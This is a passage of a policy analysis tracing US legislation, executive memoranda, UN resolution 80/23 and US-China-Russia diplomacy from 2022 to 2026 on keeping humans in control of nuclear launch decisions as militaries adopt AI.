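Most experts who reviewed the document in 2022 ignored the sentence. Kimball criticized the administration for sending "muddled messages" and for keeping the option of using nuclear weapons first. The Federation of American Scientists called the review a disappointment for arms control, largely for the same reason. The Congressional Research Service's summary, *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), covers efforts to prevent escalation in some detail but omits the sentence. On the conservative side, Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, praised the continuity with Trump's nuclear policy and objected that the administration proposed no new weapons, but he didn't discuss human control either.

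This silence fits McGuire's account, in which few people in nuclear policy took the idea seriously yet. The review came out a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its text does not use the term "AI", which might have caught a reader's eye. The silence also suggests that the statement was not a very effective signal at first. If American specialists could read the review without commenting on its promise about automation, Russian and Chinese officials might have overlooked it too.

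A clearer reaction came in March 2023, when CNAS published an extract from an article on preventing an AI nuclear catastrophe. The extract called the commitment "a valuable first step" but "not enough", because American restraint depended partly on whether rivals showed restraint too. It also warned that advances in AI would raise the danger by making semiautonomous or fully autonomous nuclear weapons possible.

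The article says the department promised to "always maintain human control over nuclear weapons". This makes the promise sound firmer than it was, since the department had committed only to keeping a human in the loop. The article's main criticism is fair, though, because the October 2022 sentence included no way to enforce the commitment. The article also calls for the other nuclear powers to follow the American example, a request the sentence did not include.

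## US policy and law after the review, 2023 to 2026

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop was not law, so a president could drop it. Over the next four years, officials and legislators tried several times to give the promise more force. By late 2026, the clearest result in law was one sentence, with no penalty attached, in the defense act for fiscal year 2025.

### What would bind a later president

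A presidential memorandum can order agencies to follow a rule, but the next president can easily revoke it. A declaration endorsed by other governments is harder to abandon quietly, though it creates no legal duty.

Congress has stronger tools, and it often uses several of them in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). A "sense of Congress" passage is a nonbinding opinion. A statement of policy is part of the law, but it usually gives officials a general principle rather than a specific order. A prohibition bars the department from doing something. A funding ban denies money for an activity, and officials who spend money on it anyway can face discipline or prosecution. Congress can soften a prohibition or a funding ban by letting the president or a cabinet secretary waive it.

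Congress could make a rule on AI and nuclear launch permanent, so that it stays in force until a later act changes it. FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes how Congress did this with the requirement to deploy at least 400 land-based missiles.

### The clause that vanished from the declaration

The first diplomatic attempt was a political declaration on military AI, which the State Department issued at a conference in The Hague on February 16, 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called its nuclear clause "a cardinal proposal". The clause repeated the language of a 2022 joint paper by the United States, Britain and France but put "States should" in front of it, which turned the three governments' commitment into advice to every government.

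On November 1, Vice President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The nuclear clause had been removed by then, as noted by CNAS (2024), which called finding a consensus on nuclear controls "a priority". The November text covers international law, testing, staff training and safeguards for military AI in general, according to the summary in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023).

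The clause was most likely removed because it had little relevance to most of the countries Washington wanted to sign. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a government without them may not care to endorse a sentence on how to use them. This explanation is inferred from who signed and is not official. The removal did not mean that US policy had changed. In 2024 the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a follow-up summit in South Korea, which, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, restored the same language and called human control "especially crucial". But the text that Washington promoted as its own model for military AI no longer mentioned nuclear weapons, even though the United States was trying to set an example on this point.

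### The 2023 bill

On April 26, 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) in the U.S. House. Senator Ed Markey led the effort in the Senate. In the bill's findings, the sponsors quoted the commission's recommendation, the 2022 review, and the February declaration, which still had its nuclear clause. They also quoted Human Rights Watch on robots' inability to feel compassion, although the commission had rejected the general ban on autonomous weapons that the group wanted.

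The commission had asked only for a public statement. The bill, which had no waiver, would have denied federal money in any fiscal year for using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch.

The bill's definitions leave a potential loophole. The bill uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An American Dead Hand that fired at targets human planners had chosen years earlier would control the timing of a launch but arguably wouldn't select targets, so the Pentagon could claim that it isn't an autonomous weapons system. The bill defines meaningful human control to include control over the time of use, which Dead Hand would lack, but that test applies only to systems that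 meet the first definition. The commission's phrase, "an AI-enabled or autonomous system", would have been harder to get around.

The ban also covers spending money "to use" such a system. Read literally, it would let the Pentagon research and build one, and would take effect only when someone switched it on or fired it. At that point, a spending restriction would be unlikely to stop them. The section's heading refers to deploying weapons, which suggests that the sponsors meant to stop such a system earlier, but a heading is weak support for a broader reading.

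AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors in the House, and no action after the bill was introduced. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) now marks the bill as defunct.

Lieu tried again that summer with an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2024. It would have required the Pentagon to set up a system ensuring that "meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon" (Kasperowicz, 2023, *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*). The drafting was better in one respect, because the department would have had to act in advance. The amendment apparently did not become law, since Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied on the subject, describes the provision that Congress passed a year later as the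 country's first policy of its kind.

### What Congress enacted

In 2024 the House approved a funding ban much like Lieu's as section 1627 of its defense bill for fiscal year 2025. House and Senate negotiators then replaced it with section 1638. In *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024), FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, described the new section as a positive step but wanted legislators to go further.

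AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the full text of the section, which became law in December 2024. It opens with a mostly enthusiastic sense of Congress that machine learning could strengthen early-warning networks, improve planning and help scientists model how weapons work, provided that it does not make the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. Under the statement of policy that follows, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

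The commission wanted to reserve the president's decision for a human, whereas section 1638 explicitly requires human action in *carrying out* that decision. The wording reasonably implies that the president will decide, but it does not rule out anything else. It omits the 2022 review's word "informing", so the requirement for human action does not extend to assessing a warning. Unlike the commission's sentence, it also protects "the validation of communications from command authorities", so AI that weakened the checks on whether a launch order is genuine would conflict with the policy.

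Encode, which helped develop the section, overstates its force in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, which claims that the measure keeps final authorization "firmly under human control". The section's key sentence uses the word "should", and the section neither cuts off money nor sets a penalty. Its main practical value is that a president cannot repeal it alone, and that an official who objects to a proposed system can point to a law.

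Congress passed another defense act a year later, and President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The legal research group LawAI lists five of the act's AI provisions as especially important, including a committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of the five is about nuclear launch, though an act this long could easily contain a smaller clause on it that the list leaves out.

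### A presidential rule and its repeal

In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security. The accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from the nuclear decisions that the 2022 review covered. This turned a public promise into an instruction to agencies, and it was more direct than any of the executive branch's earlier statements.

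The framework lasted about twenty months. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". Trump's memorandum does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" very likely refers to it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called Biden's memorandum an outdated document that burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

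The public text of the new memorandum contains no nuclear clause. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that no company can switch off a system the armed forces depend on. It also says commanders remain accountable, and it defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which is hard to reconcile with a machine giving orders. Trump gave the secretary of war, as his administration calls the secretary of defense, 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A classified annex, due in the same period, could contain a nuclear rule.

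EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to rights and privacy. On nuclear weapons, the repeal removed a prohibition but did not authorize anything, and Section 1638 is still law. The White House gave a general reason for the repeal, and nothing suggests that officials singled out the nuclear rule or even thought about it. That is worrying in a different way, because it shows how easily a broader repeal can remove such a rule.

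### The present administration's position

The administration had restated the promise a month earlier, in the national report that the United States submitted in May 2026 for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop, without exception, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The report is the closest equivalent to a newer posture review. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association's list of US statements on the subject included no posture review after 2022.

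This is nearly the 2022 sentence, but without the words "all actions critical to". The omission could broaden the promise, since the Pentagon can no longer exclude a step by calling it uncritical. It could also weaken the promise, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough, instead of one at every critical action. The wording was probably just shortened. A Republican administration kept the promise while discarding much of its predecessor's AI policy, and in November 2026 Trump also reached an understanding with Xi Jinping on human involvement in military decisions.

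Strategic Command has been eager to use AI for other tasks. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes two of its commanders, neither of whom suggested in these remarks that software should order a launch. In October 2024 the commander said that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", and saw potential for combining conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast amounts of data.

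The word "integral" may also overstate the change. Scharre and Depp (2026) describe AI in nuclear operations as "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both accounts can be true if most of the AI at Strategic Command does the same kind of analysis as AI elsewhere in the armed forces.

### The bills of 2026

Congress returned to the subject because of a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over other uses of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated in February and March. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons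 Rules*, connects the new bills to unease over these changes. Hegseth's order also made the law more important, because if a company has to permit every lawful use, the limits on military AI are whatever Congress has forbidden, and on nuclear launch Congress had enacted only a principle.

Senators proposed several versions of a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, and small differences in their verbs greatly affect what they would prohibit. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarizes one bill, S. 4113, as barring the Pentagon from using AI to "execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Because "execute" means carry out, a strict reading could ban software that relays the president's command to a submarine but allow a program that makes the launch decision and leaves a human crew to carry it out. Senator Elissa Slotkin,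 who introduced an AI Guardrails Act, described her goal more simply as ensuring that "a human is on the switch", according to her office.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* goes furthest. It would forbid the department to use AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. The ban would cover the strike-planning software that the commission's recommendation allowed. But the bill also lists nuclear targeting and launch among the "high-consequence" uses that a senior official could approve after testing, which seems inconsistent with banning both.

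Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 4, has attracted more attention in this debate than it warrants, because it has no provisions on nuclear weapons. It covers autonomous weapons and military AI in general, and would require the Pentagon to design these systems so that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The bill defines this as the ability to understand the system's circumstances, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. Being able to stop a system does not necessarily mean that a person decided to start it, which is a crucial difference for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester would also have to certify certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces received them. Several of the bill's requirements apply only "when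 appropriate given system design", which gives the department considerable discretion.

Kelly's bill did not pass on its own, but the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of it in its defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reported that the committee had adopted his measure. According to Liang's fuller account, the committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and incorporated substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the text.

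The committee also included the nuclear ban that Kelly's bill lacked. The ban would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also describes it as essentially a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. This text is closer to what the commission wanted than any other since 2021, because it prohibits machines from making the decision but does not restrict warning and planning software. It would also make the commission's statement binding. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

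The House committee's version is less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons but leaves most of the details to the department. On July 23, Senate leaders withdrew a motion to begin considering the defense bill, according to BillTrack50. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on November 17 that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, with spending and Iran the main disputes. Senator Tim Kaine expected the defense policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Late in November, Frudd (2026) confirmed that Kelly's separate bill had not passed. If the defense bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start over, though Democrats will then control both chambers.

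| Text | Who must decide | Actions covered | Money or policy | Waiver | Fate by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US declaration, February 2023 | Humans, in each state | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Policy | None needed, not binding | Clause dropped by November 2023 |
| Lieu's bill, April 2023 | A human, unspecified | Launching, and selecting or engaging targets | Money | No | Never passed |
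| Biden's framework, October 2024 | The president | Informing and executing the decision | Policy, binding on agencies | A president could revoke it | Rescinded June 2026 |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | The president, by implication | Executing the decision, validating orders | Policy, in law | None needed, no ban | In force |
| US treaty report, May 2026 | The president | Informing and executing the decision | Policy | None needed, not binding | Current policy |
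| Senate committee bill, June 2026 | Not a machine | The decision to launch or detonate | Ban on use | None reported | Not passed |

### Whether a law is worth having

The Senate committee's text would rule out only a launch that no living person has decided on. A president could still choose any response while he is alive, and if he died his successor could do the same. Opponents can argue that even this would limit the president at the worst possible moment, since nobody can foresee every attack. Lowther and McGiffin would say that a country whose leaders may die in the first minutes needs the option of automatic retaliation. A president might also claim that Congress cannot tell the commander in chief how to make decisions in war. Congress has a stronger claim to control what the Pentagon may buy and build, which is a good reason to write the rule as a limit on money, provided that it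 covers development as well as use.

A waiver would defeat much of the law's purpose, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. The president most likely to use it would be one frightened enough to want a Dead Hand. If he could use it in secret, rivals would have little reason to find the law reassuring.

The complaint about vague terms has more merit. Lieu's bill defines "meaningful human control" as human control of targeting and of the time, place and manner of use, but doesn't define control. Liang points out that the Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has also lacked a clear definition. Terms can also be too broad. Gillibrand's bill uses an earlier law's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations, so her targeting ban might cover ordinary planning software that nobody considers dangerous. The committee's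 phrase, "decision to initiate the launch", avoids most of these problems because it refers to a single step. Lawyers could still argue over whether it allows a president to approve a response in advance and let a machine choose the moment. Requiring the president to decide after an attack has begun would settle that case, but the rule would need an exception for a president who chose to strike first.

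A law requiring human control of nuclear launch decisions would be harder to revoke than a policy. In June 2026 a president revoked the most explicit version of the US policy in one line of a memorandum about buying software faster, which he could not have done to a statute. The remaining objection is that a law would be redundant, because the United States already has the policy, no official is known to be asking for an automated launch system, and the sponsors of the 2023 bill cited the existing rule themselves. But redundancy is a weak reason to oppose a law that would place almost no burden on the Pentagon if it really has no wish to automate the decision. A skeptic can fairly say that the ban would cover the step officials are least tempted to automate. Strategic Command wants AI to interpret data, and the Senate text would allow that to continue without any new nuclear limit.

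## Seeking the same promise from China and Russia, 2021 to 2026

The commission wanted the United States to promise to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands, and to press Russia, China and the other nuclear powers for the same promise. By December 2026, China had joined the United States in one sentence about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had apparently made no equivalent pledge, although President Putin had just agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks.

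### Two channels that closed

The commission wanted American diplomats to raise AI in their existing talks with Russia on strategic stability, meaning that neither side has much reason to strike first. Biden's officials held three such meetings with the Russians. Washington broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

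Only weeks earlier, in January 2022, the leaders of Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that each country intended to maintain and strengthen its measures against the unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons. The Russian text, published by TASS as *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*, does not mention AI or who must order a launch.

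This wording covers a launch caused by a rogue crew or a faulty computer, but it would allow a machine to launch as its owners intended. If a country's leaders switch on an automatic retaliation system and it fires after a real attack, they have authorized and intended the launch. The Soviet Perimeter system would have met this standard even if it could launch without a crew. The January statement is therefore a poor substitute for the pledge the commission proposed, though it shows that Russia would sign general language about launch safeguards alongside the United States.

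The commission also wanted new talks with China. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. The Arms Control Association reports that this was still their last such meeting three years later because China chose not to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

Taiwan explains why Beijing left the talks better than it explains why Beijing avoided the pledge, because Chinese representatives had already hesitated over a matching commitment in unofficial conversations before 2021. China's traditional refusal to engage in arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts in their arsenals doesn't explain much either, because a pledge to keep launch decisions in human hands wouldn't limit any country's arsenal.

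Chris McGuire, the former State Department specialist, said on ChinaTalk that Chinese officials are rarely willing to discuss nuclear policy. A country with a relatively small arsenal has some reason for secrecy, since an enemy finds it harder to plan an attack on forces and procedures it knows little about.

### The Lima sentence of November 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes those words. According to the resolution, the two governments made the affirmation in the context of military AI. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had left that connection implicit.

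Pranay Vaddi, the former arms control director at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for "a couple of years" to get a statement like this from China. The effort must have begun around 2022, when Washington made its own promise. Vaddi's account gives little support to the commission's hope that an American statement might encourage others to follow, because China followed only after long and direct persuasion. He doesn't describe the bargaining, whether Beijing received anything in return, or anything like the pressure campaign that the commission had in mind for countries that refused.

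Vaddi considered it "a win", by the standards of US-Chinese arms control, to get the same sentence into both governments' readouts, the summaries they publish after a meeting. But he added, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." The Arms Control Association calls it a "nonbinding consensus", which is about right. A readout creates no legal duty or complaints procedure, so either government could drop the promise by not mentioning it again.

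The matching sentences still have some value. Governments normally write their readouts separately and emphasize what suits them, so officials had almost certainly negotiated the shared wording, and each side had accepted that the other would publish it. This was also the first time two rival nuclear powers had jointly announced an intention about launch decisions and AI.

The promise is much narrower than the American one, and Vaddi calls it "a much simpler, less expansive statement". It covers only "the decision", while the 2022 review also covers the actions that inform a president and those that carry out his order. Beijing in effect accepted something close to the commission's original text, which also reserved only the decision for humans. A photo caption in the Arms Control Association's article on AI in nuclear command overstates the promise by saying Biden and Xi agreed that AI must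 never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. The words quoted at the United Nations do not mention execution.

Like the commission's text, the Lima sentence permits a launch that a leader orders on a false warning nobody has checked. It is less clear whether it permits a system that retaliates after the leaders are dead. That question matters more for China than for the United States, because China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders expect to decide after an attack, when some of them may have been killed. "Human control over the decision" could mean that a living person must decide then, or that someone decided beforehand to switch the system on and could have switched it off. The commission's wording had the same weakness. The Lima sentence also doesn't specify which human must be in control, so China's leaders could delegate the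 decision to a general or a duty officer without breaking it.

Vaddi says much of the discussion outside government is now about how to turn the shared statement into "something real". To do that, each side would have to learn how the other is bringing AI into its armed forces, which he calls "a well-kept secret". The statement did not commit either government to share any information with the other.

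### Resolution 80/23

Mexico and several other countries without nuclear weapons made the next attempt, proposing a resolution that the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted in the autumn of 2025, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on December 1 as resolution 80/23. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command.

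The UN General Assembly took four steps in the operative part, the part in which it demands, urges or decides something.

1. It demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not they include AI, until countries have eliminated the weapons.
2. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also put those policies into practice and voluntarily inform relevant forums about them, without harm to national security.
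3. It stressed the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed in disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty members.
4. It put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026.

The second step is close to what the commission told Washington to seek in 2021, a public statement by each of the nine nuclear powers that machines will not make the launch decision. The Assembly went a little further by asking governments to carry out the policy and report on it. But "nuclear-weapon states" normally means only the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could claim the request was not meant for them.

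The first step is much broader, because human control over a whole command system would include sensors, communications and planning. The Assembly did not define how much control it meant, so it is unclear whether software could, for example, filter satellite data without supervision. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to governments, so the word "demands" did not oblige any country to comply.

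The Assembly approved the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapons states opposed it or abstained. China did not vote against it, so it must have abstained, and India and Pakistan presumably did too.

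The United States therefore voted against a resolution that urged other governments to do much of what the commission had wanted Washington to demand of them. The Arms Control Association quotes the American delegation's objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the delegation said "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward a global governance regime for AI. The association considers the nuclear vote consistent with the same outlook, which is plausible but is not the government's own explanation.

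The Assembly voted on three texts about military AI that day, and comparing the votes helps to separate the possible motives.

| Text | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China | Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Against | Abstained | Against |
| AI in the military domain | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Against | For or absent | For or absent |
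| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For or absent |

The United States and Russia opposed all three resolutions, so we can infer little from their votes on the nuclear one about their views on human control of nuclear weapons. Britain and France opposed only the nuclear resolution. They evidently did not mind the United Nations discussing military AI, and they had already promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which the Assembly noted in the preamble. They must have objected to something else in the nuclear resolution.

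Several parts of the resolution could explain the British and French votes. The Assembly began by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position that countries with and without the weapons have long disputed. It also demanded control over entire command systems, while the British promise is about political control of the weapons. It made the subject a recurring agenda item, which would give other countries a regular chance to ask about secret procedures. Mennesson and Harjani connect the vote with concern about regulating how nuclear powers use their weapons. That concern fits the British and French votes better than the American objection to regulating AI does.

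China's abstention was consistent with the Lima sentence. Voting no would have meant opposing a text that quoted China's own words with approval, while voting yes would have committed it, at least politically, to human control over much more than the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step toward lower risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. That divide is the main problem, because a promise of human control is supposed to reassure the governments that fear each other's weapons, and none of them voted for this version. The vote did show that at least 118 countries would approve of a nuclear power that made the promise, which may matter to a government that wants their votes on other issues.

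### The treaty conference of 2026

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a conference to review it about every five years. The 2026 conference was another chance to get all five recognized nuclear powers to make the same promise. Britain, France and the United States had issued their joint promise for the previous conference, and the United States restated its own in its report for the 2026 conference.

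The conference ended in May without an agreed final document. The chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still failed to get consensus, according to Perry World House. Any AI language in the earlier drafts therefore never became a joint commitment. The failure was about far more than AI, so it does not show that any country rejected human control.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal for obstructing an extension. Its researchers nevertheless think AI might offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear subjects, partly because concern about AI has created some diplomatic momentum. They also point out that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm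 that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. By this distinction, the Lima sentence is a disavowal rather than a formal commitment.

### Washington, September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on September 24, two months before the Shenzhen summit. Xi said that China and the United States had a responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). He was talking about AI in general and did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks.

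Before the meeting, Trump had posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more interested in talks and had proposed that each government notify the other of certain AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the visit produced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round planned for November.

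Either the dialogue or the channel could be useful in a nuclear crisis. If an American AI system misbehaved on a military network, officers might want to tell Beijing quickly that it was an accident. But Aalok Mehta of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. Nothing in these reports connects either one to nuclear command.

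### What the three presidents signed up to in Shenzhen

Prospects for an agreement briefly seemed better in November. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that China, Russia and the United States were trying to agree on language about AI in nuclear command before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that representatives of the three countries had consulted intensively for weeks, and that working groups had discussed the use of AI in critical weapons systems and a joint statement against nuclear war. One source said the talks focused on areas where agreement was possible, particularly AI in nuclear command and control.

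Xi, Putin and Trump met on November 19, in the first summit of the leaders of the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point declaration. They promised to reform the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. In the last point, they repeated the 2022 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

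The declaration does not mention AI. The Kremlin's version, summarized in Накануне.RU's *Россия, Китай и США договорились не развязывать ядерную войну* (2026), has the same four points. The journalist Ozimek found that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries had published texts that differ mainly in the order of the countries. So it is unlikely that one government left an AI clause out of its translation.

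The newspaper's report was therefore half right at best. The three leaders issued a statement against nuclear war, as its sources had said they might, but this was easy to predict because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had endorsed the same formula in 1985 and all three countries had repeated it in 2022. If diplomats were also negotiating about AI, the talks may have failed because Trump did not want limits on the technology, Russia did not want to discuss its command system, or there was too little time. The sources may also have exaggerated how far the talks had gone.

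AI could still come up in the new dialogue, since the presidents did not publish a list of subjects. They also did not announce a date or name the negotiators, and the Arms Control Association notes that they laid out no steps toward managing nuclear risks. A small change in China's position may help, because talks about who may order a launch would be easier to hold if they did not have to wait for agreement on weapon numbers. In remarks that the official news agency Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons over time, but did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China would negotiate. He did not withdraw that demand, however, and Trump told Fox News the same morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons.

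### What Trump and Xi agreed between themselves

Trump and Xi also met separately in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Reuters reported his remarks in an article that AsiaOne carried as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

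Xinhua gave a different account. According to Rediff (2026), which presented both accounts, the agency reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, which summarizes the Chinese readout in more detail, also presents this as something Xi said should happen. Neither summary of the Chinese account attributes a reply to Trump on the subject or mentions military decisions.

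Xi had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September. The wording Xinhua reported in November was therefore China's established language about AI in general. It does not confirm the new military understanding that Bessent described. Both accounts could be true, because leaders often agree on more than they publish, but China has not endorsed Bessent's version in the reports that compare them.

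| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to Xinhua | Three-power declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions and major military actions | AI in general | Nuclear war and nuclear risks |
| Role of humans | Control | Involvement | Control | Not mentioned |
| Nuclear weapons named | Yes | No | No | Yes |
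| AI named or implied | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Form | Same sentence in both readouts | One official's interview | Xi's words to Trump | Joint text |

Bessent's version covers more than the Lima sentence but gives humans a weaker role. Major military actions include nuclear launches and many conventional attacks, such as a strike on an enemy's missile forces that might start a nuclear war. An understanding that included those conventional attacks would address a danger that the commission's pledge did not cover. But a person can be "involved" in an attack, or "in the loop", without making the decision. Bessent also spoke of decisions that the AI "makes", which suggests that he did not mean to reserve all of them for humans.

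He also did not say what counts as a major action, so an automatic defense against incoming missiles might or might not be one. Nor did he say how either government could find out whether the other was keeping to the understanding. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

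Bessent was well placed to know about the AI discussions, since he had met his Chinese counterpart about them in September. But he runs the Treasury and has no responsibility for military command. He also had a reason to present the understanding as firm, because he listed it among the trip's major achievements. At one point he said competition had nothing to do with it "when it says that both sides agree", which sounds like a reference to a document but was probably just loose phrasing in an interview. If there is a text, publishing it in both countries would settle most of these doubts.

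Poor relations between the two countries also put the understanding at risk. Days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on China's access to advanced AI chips. On the day of the summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His administration had already voted against the UN resolution, but it was willing to claim an agreement with Xi on a similar principle. It apparently objects less to the principle than to other countries writing and supervising the rules. A promise between two leaders avoids that problem but depends heavily on them. Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

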